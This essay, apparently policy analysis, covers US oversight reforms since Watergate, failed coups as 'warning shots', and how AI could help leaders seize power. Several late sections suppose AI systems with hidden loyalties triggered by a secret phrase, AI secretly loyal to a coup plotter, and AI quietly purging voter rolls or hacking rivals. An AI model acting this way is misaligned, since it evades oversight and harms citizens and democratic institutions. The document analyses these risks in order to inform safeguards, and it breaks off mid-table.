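The War Powers Resolution of 1973 had more to do with Vietnam than with Watergate. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to tell Congress within 48 hours and to end their involvement within 60 days, plus up to 30 for withdrawal, unless Congress authorises the operation. Presidents have usually sent the reports but avoided the deadline. When Barack Obama's administration kept bombing Libya past the sixtieth day in 2011, it argued that a campaign with no ground troops and little risk of American casualties didn't count as "hostilities". Courts have dismissed the lawsuits that members of Congress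 brought to enforce the limit.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share records about individuals and lets people see and correct their own files. It is still in force but has wide exceptions, including one for any "routine use" an agency has announced. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit under the Act continued.

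The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Before then, a few senior members had overseen the agencies informally, and some preferred not to know much. Both committees still exist, but they depend on the executive branch for information. The Reagan administration hid its arms sales to Iran from them for most of 1986, until a Lebanese magazine revealed the sales.

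The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court and required the government to get its approval for wiretaps in the United States aimed at foreign spies. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without the court's approval. The Justice Department later argued that his powers as commander-in-chief allowed this, and that Congress had authorised it by voting for the use of force against those behind the attacks. Critics answered that FISA already covered wartime, and allowed only fifteen days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declared war.

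The *Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. A federal judge ruled it unlawful, but an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had listened to them, a problem that also defeated *Clapper v. Amnesty* later. Bush moved the surveillance under the FISA court in 2007, after evading FISA for about five years. In 2008 Congress protected the phone companies from lawsuits and loosened FISA by authorising broad warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702, which it has to renew periodically.

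Still, the programme stayed secret for only four years, compared with thirty for SHAMROCK. One reason may be that FISA gave officials a definite basis for objecting. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, contacted the *Times* after noticing that some cases were bypassing the normal court process. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme as lawful. He and the FBI's director prepared to resign, and Bush changed part of the programme.

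The independent counsel law of 1978 is the only one of the main reforms that has lapsed entirely. It let a panel of judges appoint an outside prosecutor to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could remove that prosecutor only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988. But Republicans came to resent the long investigation of the Iran arms sales, and Democrats the investigation of Bill Clinton, and Congress let the law expire in 1999. Special counsels now work under Justice Department regulations, which an administration can rewrite.

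### The disputes over watchdogs and spending

The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed investigators inside federal agencies to look for fraud and abuse. Presidents could remove them but had to explain why to Congress. In his first term, Donald Trump removed several, saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. As Law & Crime recounts, Congress responded in 2022 by requiring detailed, case-specific reasons in addition to 30 days' notice.

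On the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving that notice. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes the dismissals as two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Eight of the inspectors sued. Government Executive (2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, since he could then give notice and remove them again 30 days later. Congress had learned from the earlier dismissals and tightened the law, but its changes could delay a determined president by only a month.

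America First Legal, a conservative legal group, defended the president in the case. It argued that presidents can generally remove their appointees at will, that no exception covers inspectors general, and that reinstating them would make executive officials less accountable. That argument became stronger on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent.

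According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The dissent replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their for-cause removal protection.

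*Slaughter* did not settle the position of inspectors general, and in July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next stage of their case. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior appointee, from being fired. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear the case of two dismissed immigration judges who say it can, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). If they lose, Congress would find it harder to bring back anything like the independent counsel, whom the Court treated as an inferior officer in 1988. Congress could instead take powers away from the agencies the president now controls. But as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, a president would probably veto that, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override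 the veto.

The dispute over spending concerns the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which followed Nixon's refusal to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and can withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress doesn't agree, the president has to release the money. The procedure can still work as intended. In July 2025 Congress cancelled some spending at Trump's request, the first time since 1992 that a president had succeeded this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

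Later that summer, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, reports that no president had used this manoeuvre, called a "pocket rescission", in nearly fifty years. Trump used a second one on September 25, 2026, with five days left in the budget year and the House in recess. It covered about $810 million, mostly in health, education and other domestic programmes.

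The White House argues that the Act permits pocket rescissions because it doesn't expressly forbid them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, says that under the Act's plain wording the money must be available for spending unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports both positions and that Trump's budget director, Russ Vought, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan".

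Courts haven't settled who is right. In the foreign aid case, a district judge ordered the administration to commit the money, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let it keep withholding about $4 billion. The Court thought the Act probably barred the aid groups from suing, and gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs, but said its order was not a final ruling. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called the harm to the executive "just the price of living under a Constitution" that gives Congress control of spending (quoted in Public Citizen, 2025). Opponents have also challenged the 2026 rescission in court. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, which argues that both rescissions were illegal, notes that no court has ruled for the administration on the merits.

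If private groups can't sue, enforcement falls to GAO. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports that a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that only GAO can bring such cases. Some Republicans want GAO to sue. The comptroller general, whom the president nominates, would bring the case, but a news item that the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy listed in October 2026 described little progress towards installing a permanent one.

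The administration has also lost important cases. In March 2026 an appeals court unanimously upheld an order against its government-wide spending freeze, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026). In August 2026 the full D.C. Circuit ruled 6–4 that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably acted unlawfully when it terminated billions of dollars in climate grants. But the court put its judgment on hold so the agency could go to the Supreme Court, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). By then, about eighteen months had passed since the agency froze the money.

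### Why the learning worked, and how well it lasted

The intelligence committees and the FISA court have lasted best. Each has its own members and staff and a regular part in the government's work, so a president who bypasses them has to do it secretly or explain why. The weaker reforms mostly required presidents to report something or meet a deadline, but gave nobody a reliable way to enforce the requirement. Even so, some of them worked for a long time. For almost half a century after the Impoundment Control Act passed, no president made a serious attempt to use a pocket rescission against Congress.

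The Act may have lasted partly because agencies had their own reasons to respect it. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) explains that agencies that ignored Congress's wishes could expect Congress to punish them in the next year's budget, so courts rarely had to step in. This works only if agencies care more about next year's budget than about the president's orders, and if Congress is willing to punish them.

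The original reforms had also depended on unusually good conditions. The opposition controlled Congress, insiders talked to reporters, and burglars happened to choose an FBI office with revealing files. Nixon kept tapes, obeyed the order to hand them over, and resigned when he lost his party's support. If he had burned the tapes in 1973, he might well have finished his term. Several of these conditions existed because the framers of the Constitution had divided power nearly two centuries earlier, so the most successful case of reactive adaptation relied heavily on anticipatory adaptation.

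Some of the conditions look weaker now. Judges normally presume that officials have acted properly and told them the truth, which saves courts from checking everything. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents government conduct since January 2025 that has given courts reason to stop presuming this. A court that can't rely on the government's account of its own actions will find it harder to tell whether the government has obeyed an order.

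### Which links AI would weaken

Cotter, Tamm and Comey each had a job that AI might one day do. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) considers what happens to the American separation of powers if AI systems replace much of the federal workforce. A human official has reasons to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects officials who refuse, a later president might prosecute those who obey, and some officials would refuse as a matter of conscience. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect developers to optimise the government's AI systems for obedience, ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

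They also expect such systems not to leak, because the government will want AI that keeps its secrets. Leaks and whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. To avoid such exposure, officials might give their most controversial work to AI.

AI might not make small secret programmes much easier to hide. SHAMROCK stayed secret for thirty years, even though it relied on human staff and on employees at three private companies. If a programme needs only a few dozen people, the government can already hide it for a long time. AI would make more difference to something like the mass arrest of political opponents, which today needs thousands of people, any of whom might call a reporter.

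Replacing officials may also be harder than it sounds. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that a president could use AI trained on his preferences to spread them through the whole executive branch, even if that AI couldn't match people at every task. In a conversation with Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that AI could do this reliably within three to five years, since a president's preferences can be unstable and officials often bring up facts the president didn't know. Rozenshtein replied that AI only has to do better than the present system, and that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would matter a great deal. If people stay involved in most decisions, some of them can still refuse orders or leak information.

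AI could also make abuses harder to trace. The Watergate burglars carried address books that helped link them to the White House, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI system could hack a rival politician without revealing that it worked for the government. Intelligence committees would face what Rozenshtein, borrowing a term from the law professor Ashley Deeks, calls a "double black box", in which even the AI's designers can't fully explain its decisions and secrecy rules keep most outsiders from examining it.

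At the enforcement stage, the main problem is speed. A court can issue an injunction against an unlawful action only if somebody asks for one before the action is complete. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could act too fast for this, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which is difficult to win from the federal government. The pocket rescissions show how timing can defeat review even without AI. With AI, an agency might review and cancel 50,000 grants overnight, or freeze the accounts of every opposition group the day before an election. A judge might not rule against the freeze until a week later, after the election.

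On the other hand, AI could make abuse much easier to prove, because a system can log every instruction it receives and everything it does. The Church Committee had to piece together decades-old programmes from scattered files and the memories of people who had reasons to forget. Investigators with complete logs could search for every order to monitor a senator. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's AI could be designed to report abuses to Congress, give committees automatic updates, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders, which might make it a more reliable source of evidence than a frightened official.

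Nixon's tapes are the closest precedent for AI logs. They recorded him automatically and settled what witnesses had disputed for a year. But investigators needed Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, to reveal that the tapes existed, and they needed Nixon to obey the Supreme Court. Even then, one tape had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. Logs would have the same weaknesses if the administration under investigation controlled the only copy. Congress could require agencies to send a protected copy to a court or to GAO as the logs are made. It would have to pass that law before the abuse, while the president was still willing to sign it or enough members were willing to override a veto.

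## Failed seizures of power as warnings

Congress could learn from Watergate because Nixon's abuses left Congress intact. A failed attempt to seize power outright offers the same opportunity to learn. A *warning shot* is a failed or partial abuse that institutions survive and could learn from. People who would rather not legislate in advance can reasonably hope for one, because if the first AI-enabled power grab fails, lawmakers will know what one looks like and can write rules against the next.

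An attempted power grab is useful as a warning only if it fails, enough people recognise it as an attempt, and reform follows before somebody tries again. Spain failed to learn from one warning before it acted on another. In November 1978, the authorities discovered a plan by Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard, to seize the prime minister and his cabinet. Many officers dismissed the plan as café talk. A military court sentenced Tejero to seven months and let him keep his rank. On February 23, 1981, he marched into parliament with a pistol and about 200 armed guards.

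### Six failed attempts

| Case | What the plotters tried | Why it failed | What institutions did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1981 | Civil Guards took parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into Valencia | The king ordered the army to uphold the constitution | Courts jailed the leaders, and governments put the army under firmer civilian control | No overt coup attempt since |
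| United States, 2021 | Donald Trump pressed his vice president to reject electoral votes, and supporters stormed the Capitol | The vice president refused, and Congress finished the count overnight | Prosecutors charged the rioters, and Congress rewrote the counting rules in 2022 | Trump pardoned most of the rioters in 2025 |
| Brazil, 2022–23 | Jair Bolsonaro sought military help to overturn his defeat, and supporters stormed government buildings | The heads of the army and air force refused | The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in 2025 | His allies in Congress tried to shorten the sentences |
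| South Korea, 2024 | President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament | Lawmakers got inside and voted it down | Courts removed and convicted Yoon, and parliament tightened the martial law rules | His main appeal is pending, and a constitutional amendment failed |
| Germany, 1923 | Adolf Hitler took Bavaria's leaders captive in a Munich beer hall | The army and police stayed loyal | A court gave Hitler five years, of which he served about nine months | He became chancellor in 1933 |
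| Venezuela, 1992 | Hugo Chávez led army units against the president | The president escaped and rallied the rest of the army | The government jailed Chávez, then dropped the charges in 1994 | He won the presidency in 1998 |

The plotters in Madrid, Caracas and Seoul all had armed men in the right places, so lack of force doesn't explain their failures very well. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, gives a better explanation in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so want to be on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince each unit that the others have already joined. This is why plotters try to seize radio stations, and why a tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the rest don't know how many of them still back the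 government.

Tejero held parliament at gunpoint, but he didn't control what the army believed. King Juan Carlos spent the night phoning regional commanders, and shortly after 1 a.m. he appeared on television in uniform to say that he had ordered them to defend the constitution. In Caracas, President Carlos Andrés Pérez escaped his besieged palace and reached a television studio, so the country could see that he was free and still giving orders.

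### Warnings that led to reform or punishment

Spain responded effectively to its second warning, the failed coup of February 1981. Tejero and the general who had sent out the tanks were each sentenced to 30 years in prison. The intelligence service uncovered another plot, planned for the day before the October 1982 election, and the government that won that election put the chiefs of staff under the defence minister. Spain also joined NATO and the European Community in those years and grew much richer, so it is hard to say how much of its later stability comes from the reforms.

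South Korea's response is more recent and more contested. Yoon, whose opponents controlled the legislature, announced martial law late on December 3, 2024. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* describes how lawmakers broke through the armed soldiers and police around the National Assembly and gathered enough votes to overturn the decree within hours. They could react this way because of an anticipatory safeguard in the 1987 constitution, which obliges a president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it.

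The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that Yoon maintains the decree was a legitimate use of his authority, that prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, and that the court plans to rule on January 26, 2027. A seven-year sentence, mainly for using his bodyguards to resist arrest, became final in July. On December 4, an appeal court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23, according to *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (Xinhua, 2026). That case concerns drones Yoon sent over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors say he sent them to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

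Changing the law has been harder than punishing Yoon. International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025) reports that the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act in July 2025 to bar soldiers and police from entering its building without the Speaker's approval or otherwise obstructing lawmakers. Soldiers could break this rule, but it gives a hesitant officer a clear reason to refuse an illegal order, much as FISA did for officials in the Bush administration.

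A stronger reform failed in May 2026. According to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, six parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which martial law would lapse immediately if the Assembly voted against it or did not approve it within 48 hours. If troops kept lawmakers out of the chamber, martial law would then have ended, instead of staying in force as it does under the present rule.

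The amendment needed 191 of 286 votes, and Yoon's former party, the People Power Party, boycotted the first vote and then announced a filibuster against the second. The Speaker now hopes to amend the constitution by 2027. Park (2026) reports in *Assembly to lead constitutional amendment; Speaker rules out Lee's reelection* that his plan would also let future presidents serve two four-year terms. The change would not apply to the current president, Lee Jae Myung, but the People Power Party still alleges that the plan would benefit him. Ji (2026) reports in *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable* that Lee promised "robust institutional safeguards", including constitutional reform, on the second anniversary of the decree. A South Korean president can still declare martial law alone, and lawmakers would again have to get into the chamber to end it.

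After January 6, 2021, the United States reformed its rules for counting electoral votes but later undid most of the punishment for that day's events. Trump had wanted Vice President Mike Pence, who was presiding over the count, to reject votes from states that Joe Biden had won. Pence refused, and the crowd that stormed the Capitol delayed the count by only a few hours. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 states that the vice president's role is purely ceremonial, and it raises the support needed for an objection from one member of each chamber to a fifth of each chamber. Kamala Harris presided over the count of her own defeat in January 2025 without incident, but this was an easy test of the new rules because she had already conceded.

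The Senate acquitted Trump in 2021, and prosecutors dropped the federal case against him after he won the 2024 election. On his first day back in office he pardoned about 1,500 people and commuted the sentences of 14 others, calling the prosecutions "a grave national injustice". Many of his supporters agree and think courts treated protesters as insurrectionists. Whether or not the pardons were justified, they give someone asked to help an incumbent stay in office reason to expect a pardon if the attempt succeeds, or even if it fails and the incumbent's party wins later. The counting law is still in force, but it blocks only one method of keeping power.

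Brazil has relied mostly on punishment. Investigators found that after losing the 2022 election, Jair Bolsonaro discussed a draft decree to overturn the result with the heads of the armed forces. The army and air force commanders testified that they had refused. On January 8, 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Two of the main charges, for attempting a coup and violently attacking the democratic order, came from a 2021 law that Bolsonaro had signed. That December, Congress passed a bill to shorten the sentences, and Lula vetoed it on the third anniversary of the riot.

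### Warnings that institutions wasted

Hitler learned more from the failed Munich putsch of 1923 than the German state did. On November 8, he forced Bavaria's leaders at gunpoint to pledge their support, but they reneged as soon as they got away. The next day, police fired on his march and the putsch collapsed. Sympathetic judges gave him the minimum sentence for treason and declined to deport him to his native Austria. Bavaria lifted its ban on his party in early 1925. By then, Hitler had decided to seek power through elections and legal appointment, which the German state was much less prepared to stop than a march.

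Venezuela had even less time to learn. Chávez attempted a coup in February 1992, and other officers attempted a second in November, while he was still in prison. When the first attempt failed, the government let him go on television to tell his men to surrender. He spoke for about a minute, said they had not achieved their aims "for now", and became famous. The next elected president, Rafael Caldera, freed him. After winning the 1998 election, Chávez used a new constitution and loyal courts to weaken the checks on his power. Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela is the best example of an executive coup from start to finish.

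Whatever preparations both countries made were for another armed revolt, not for the same man to return through elections. An obvious remedy is to ban failed plotters from office, though a government could use the same power against honest rivals. Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, but for a separate abuse.

### How often the first attempt succeeds

A first attempt to seize power can serve as a warning shot only if it fails. Of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne found between 1950 and 2010, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s but not reliably less successful. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 succeeded.

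The share has hardly changed in later versions of the data. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a self-published study, counts 491 attempts, about half of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes up to 2024. Powell and Thyne still update the list, most recently for an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and have announced plans for substantial revisions.

A separate dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to early 2026 and uses a broader definition. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Successes make up 54% of launched coups, but only 41% of the total if conspiracies count as failures. The lower figure may be the better guide here, because a plot discovered early can also be a warning, as Tejero's first one should have been. But conspiracies are hard to count. Powell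 and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press misses many of them and governments invent others to justify repression.

These rates may also be too low for the cases that matter most. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so Yoon's decree would not appear in their data. Unlike a rebellious colonel, a sitting leader starts with an army used to obeying them and some claim to be acting legally.

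### The warning probability

Suppose the first serious attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, suppose that the failure leads to reform in time with probability *u*. A useful warning requires a failure, which has probability 1 − *s*, and then timely reform, which has probability *u* given the failure. Multiplying these gives the *warning probability*, *w*:

*w* = (1 − *s*)*u*

If *s* = 0.5, roughly the historical rate for coups, and *u* = 0.6, then *w* = (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3. If AI raised *s* to 0.8 and *u* stayed the same, *w* would fall to (1 − 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.12. Institutions could not make up the difference even if they responded to every failure with timely reform, because *w* cannot exceed 1 − *s*, which is 0.2 in the second case.

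The value of *u* is a guess that combines recognition and reform. If people recognise three-quarters of failed attempts for what they were, and reform follows in time after 80% of those, *u* is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. We can't get a better estimate from the six cases above, because they are famous cases rather than a random sample. Munich and Caracas are well known largely because the plotters later took power.

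The formula also ignores second chances. A country that wastes one warning may get another, as Spain did. If plotters keep trying until one succeeds or reform stops them, with the same odds each time, the chance that reform comes first is

(1 − *s*)*u* / [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)]

The denominator is the chance that a given attempt either succeeds or produces a useful warning. For *s* = 0.5 the result is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, and for *s* = 0.8 it is 0.12/0.92, or about 0.13. Second chances therefore help somewhat when attempts often fail, and hardly at all when they usually succeed. Learning from seizures abroad would raise the chance of a useful warning above *w*, but the increase would be smallest for the leading AI state.

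### Whether AI makes success more likely

A plot with fewer participants is less likely to leak. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 1% chance of giving it away. A plot of 200 people then stays secret about 13% of the time, and a plot of 10 people about 90% of the time. AI that did the work of the other 190 would remove most of the chances to catch the plot early. It would also replace people like the Brazilian commanders who knew of the plan and refused to join.

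Careful plotters can also choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success, because those who fail risk prison, exile or death. The success rate in the data therefore covers only the attempts that somebody thought worth making. If plotters could judge their chances perfectly, they would launch only coups that would succeed, leaving no failed coups to learn from.

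About half of coup attempts fail, so plotters evidently judge badly. Singh's account suggests this is because the outcome depends on what thousands of soldiers will believe about one another, which a plotter can't find out without asking them. AI could remove much of this uncertainty. A commander could run a robot unit through simulated orders a thousand times beforehand, which nobody can do with a human regiment. Davidson points out on AXRP that the plotter also wouldn't need to control every system. It might be enough for a tenth of them to be secretly loyal to the plotter while the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So an AI soldier that freezes when its orders conflict could help a coup succeed, even though that design sounds cautious.

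Waiting has drawbacks, though. Suppose a plotter has a 40% chance of success now and expects an 80% chance in two years. If we ignore the consequences of failure, waiting is the better choice only when the risk of losing the opportunity in the meantime is below one half, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The risk might well be higher for a general nearing retirement, a president who expects to lose an election, or an executive whose company is about to lose its lead over rivals. If AI is improving quickly, the plotter may also fear that somebody else will act first.

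Some people will be incompetent enough to try to seize power with AI too early. AI could persuade an ambitious governor or colonel that seizing power has become easy, particularly if it tends to flatter users. The systems could then break down, misread the situation, or refuse the order. A refusal could be a very good warning, since the institution would survive and have a record of the request. How often such attempts fail depends on who has access to AI. If many people can use capable but unreliable systems years before anyone has exclusive use of much better ones, a failed attempt will probably come before any successful one.

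That is a reason for hope, but it applies least to Forethought's scenarios of exclusive access, where *s* is probably higher than the historical 0.5. *s* and *u* are also not independent. If AI lets competent plotters succeed more often, a larger share of the failures will come from incompetent ones, and people learn less from those failures. A legislature that watched a colonel lose control of his drones might conclude that such plots don't work. If *s* rose to 0.8 and *u* therefore fell from 0.6 to 0.3, *w* would be only 0.06.

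### What an AI-related warning shot would look like

The clearest warning would be a failed attempt like the one in Seoul in 2024, but with machines in place of some of the soldiers. A president would order police drones to seal off the legislature, the drones' software would reject the order or operators would shut the drones down, and legislators would vote to remove the president. The attempt would be public, and a ban on using such drones near the legislature might pass within months.

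Most warnings would probably be less visible:

- An auditor finds that a model in use by the army obeys one company executive when it sees a certain phrase.
- Engineers report that their chief executive asked an internal AI system to hide a loyalty in its successor.
- A minister tells the ministry's AI agents to freeze the opposition's bank accounts before an election, and they send the order to a court.
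- A mayor wins a close election after an AI system quietly strikes thousands of eligible people from the voter roll.

These cases are harder to recognize as attempts to seize power than Tejero's entry into the Spanish parliament with soldiers, because each could have an innocent explanation. The secret phrase might be a leftover testing tool, the engineers might bear a grudge, the minister might have suspected money laundering, and the voter roll might contain an ordinary software error.

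Intent is hard to prove even when there are human witnesses. South Korea's former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, helped assemble ministers for the meeting that preceded martial law. An appeal court concluded that he wanted to make the decree look legitimate and sentenced him to 15 years. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned that conviction by nine votes to three, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help, and he had testified that he tried to talk then-President Yoon out of it. KSL reports that the ruling party called the decision a "judicial insurrection" and that some of its leaders threatened to seek the chief justice's impeachment. A week later the same court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge and held that suspicion alone can't support a conviction, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*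 (2026). That standard is right for imprisoning someone, but a country that waited for such proof before changing its rules might wait too long. An AI system between the official and the act makes intent even harder to prove, because the official can say that the system misunderstood.

Partisans also have reasons to disagree about what happened. A party whose leader tried to seize power loses votes and perhaps members if it calls the event an attempted coup, while its opponents gain from using that label as widely as possible. Each side can then point to the other's motives. On the second anniversary of martial law, Prokerala's *South Korea* (2026) reported that the ruling party was demanding an apology, while the People Power Party's leadership stayed away from the commemoration and accused the ruling bloc of exploiting the incident. Some People Power Party lawmakers did apologise, and its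 floor leader called the decree "tragic". The parties at least agreed that soldiers had surrounded the parliament, which happened in front of television cameras, but in an AI case they might not agree that anything had happened.

Disagreement matters most when reform needs more than a simple majority. South Korea's constitutional amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly, so the former president's party could block it. Such thresholds exist partly to stop incumbents from rewriting the constitution for their own benefit, but they also let a plotter's party block reforms prompted by the plot.

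Too much agreement can also be dangerous if the government controls the account of what happened. A government that invents a plot, or exaggerates a real one, can use it to gain powers it already wanted. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's rulers purged far more people than could have taken part in it. A government could similarly claim that the opposition's software or a rival company's AI models had hidden loyalties, and that the evidence was too sensitive to publish. Opponents who had learned to distrust such claims might then dismiss a true one.

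## The Collingridge dilemma when the technology shifts political power

Legislators who don't want to wait for a failed seizure of power have to write rules for AI systems that may not exist yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

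One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. It had little chance of predicting smog, or suburbs where people can't buy milk without driving. Those effects became obvious only after millions of people had bought cars and chosen their homes and jobs assuming they would drive. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, tries to find such problems earlier.

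### Why late control costs so much

Collingridge used the term *control cost* for what it takes to correct a mistaken decision. Part of it is sunk investment, since the owners of an unwanted power station still have to repay what they borrowed to build it. Much of the rest comes from *entrenchment*, in which other technologies and habits come to depend on the original technology. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

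Organised interests also resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how groups with a stake in a technology form as it spreads. These groups can include experts. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, advised the company that sold the lead additive for petrol, and his findings led to a safety limit that turned out to be wrong.

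Entrenchment can hide the mistake. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand. Utilities build large power stations to meet the forecast, customers get used to plentiful electricity, and demand rises. The forecast then looks correct, although smaller plants and less waste might have served everyone just as well. Similarly, an agency could cut staff because it expects AI software to replace them, then cite the staff shortage as proof that it needs the software.

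His remedy was to choose options whose errors people can find quickly and correct cheaply. Suppose a benefits agency can automate all its offices at once, which saves $100 million if the system works and costs $150 million to reverse if it doesn't. Automating one region at a time would save only $70 million but cost $10 million to reverse. If *q* is the chance that the system is a mistake, the expected gains in millions are:

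- all at once: 100(1 − *q*) − 150*q* = 100 − 250*q*
- one region at a time: 70(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 70 − 80*q*

The slower plan is better if *q* is above about 18%. Collingridge distrusted expressing ignorance as a single probability, so he would have questioned any estimate of *q*. He preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knew the control costs. Legislators can apply this advice by writing rules that are easy to revise.

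### When the people under control can refuse

Late control works more often than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that rich countries let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up. Carmakers could lobby and sue, and regulators often lost the early fights. But carmakers couldn't dismiss the inspectors, and the case for control became easier to win as the pollution grew.

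With AI that shifts political power, growth can have the opposite effect. A president who uses AI to monitor and replace officials becomes harder to restrain as that use spreads. Cost is then no longer the main obstacle. Congress might be willing to pay the $150 million to reverse a mistake, but the officials who run the system might refuse to make the change.

The same article attributes nuclear power's safety record to strong control, which made up for poor knowledge of the risks. There were few plants, their operators were competent, and almost everyone agreed that governments should regulate them strictly. According to the article, control is hardest when the risks depend on how people and governments respond to a technology, or when the technology, such as AI, is too loosely defined to regulate neatly. An AI-enabled power grab could combine poor knowledge with weak control.

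Collingridge also distinguished correcting an error from controlling a technology's direction. An agency can rewrite an AI system's instructions in an afternoon, so its errors may be very easy to correct for anyone with access to those instructions. This helps outsiders only if they can order the change and check that it happened. The same access also lets an incumbent make a harmless system harmful just as quickly.

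### How hard federal AI would be to withdraw

The best public evidence of how entrenched AI has become in the US government is an inventory from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). As of April 14, 2026, it listed 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. For example, NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

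About half of the uses, 1,818, are deployed or in pilot by the official count, which Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a separate tally of OMB's file, puts the deployed share at only 29%:

| Stage | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
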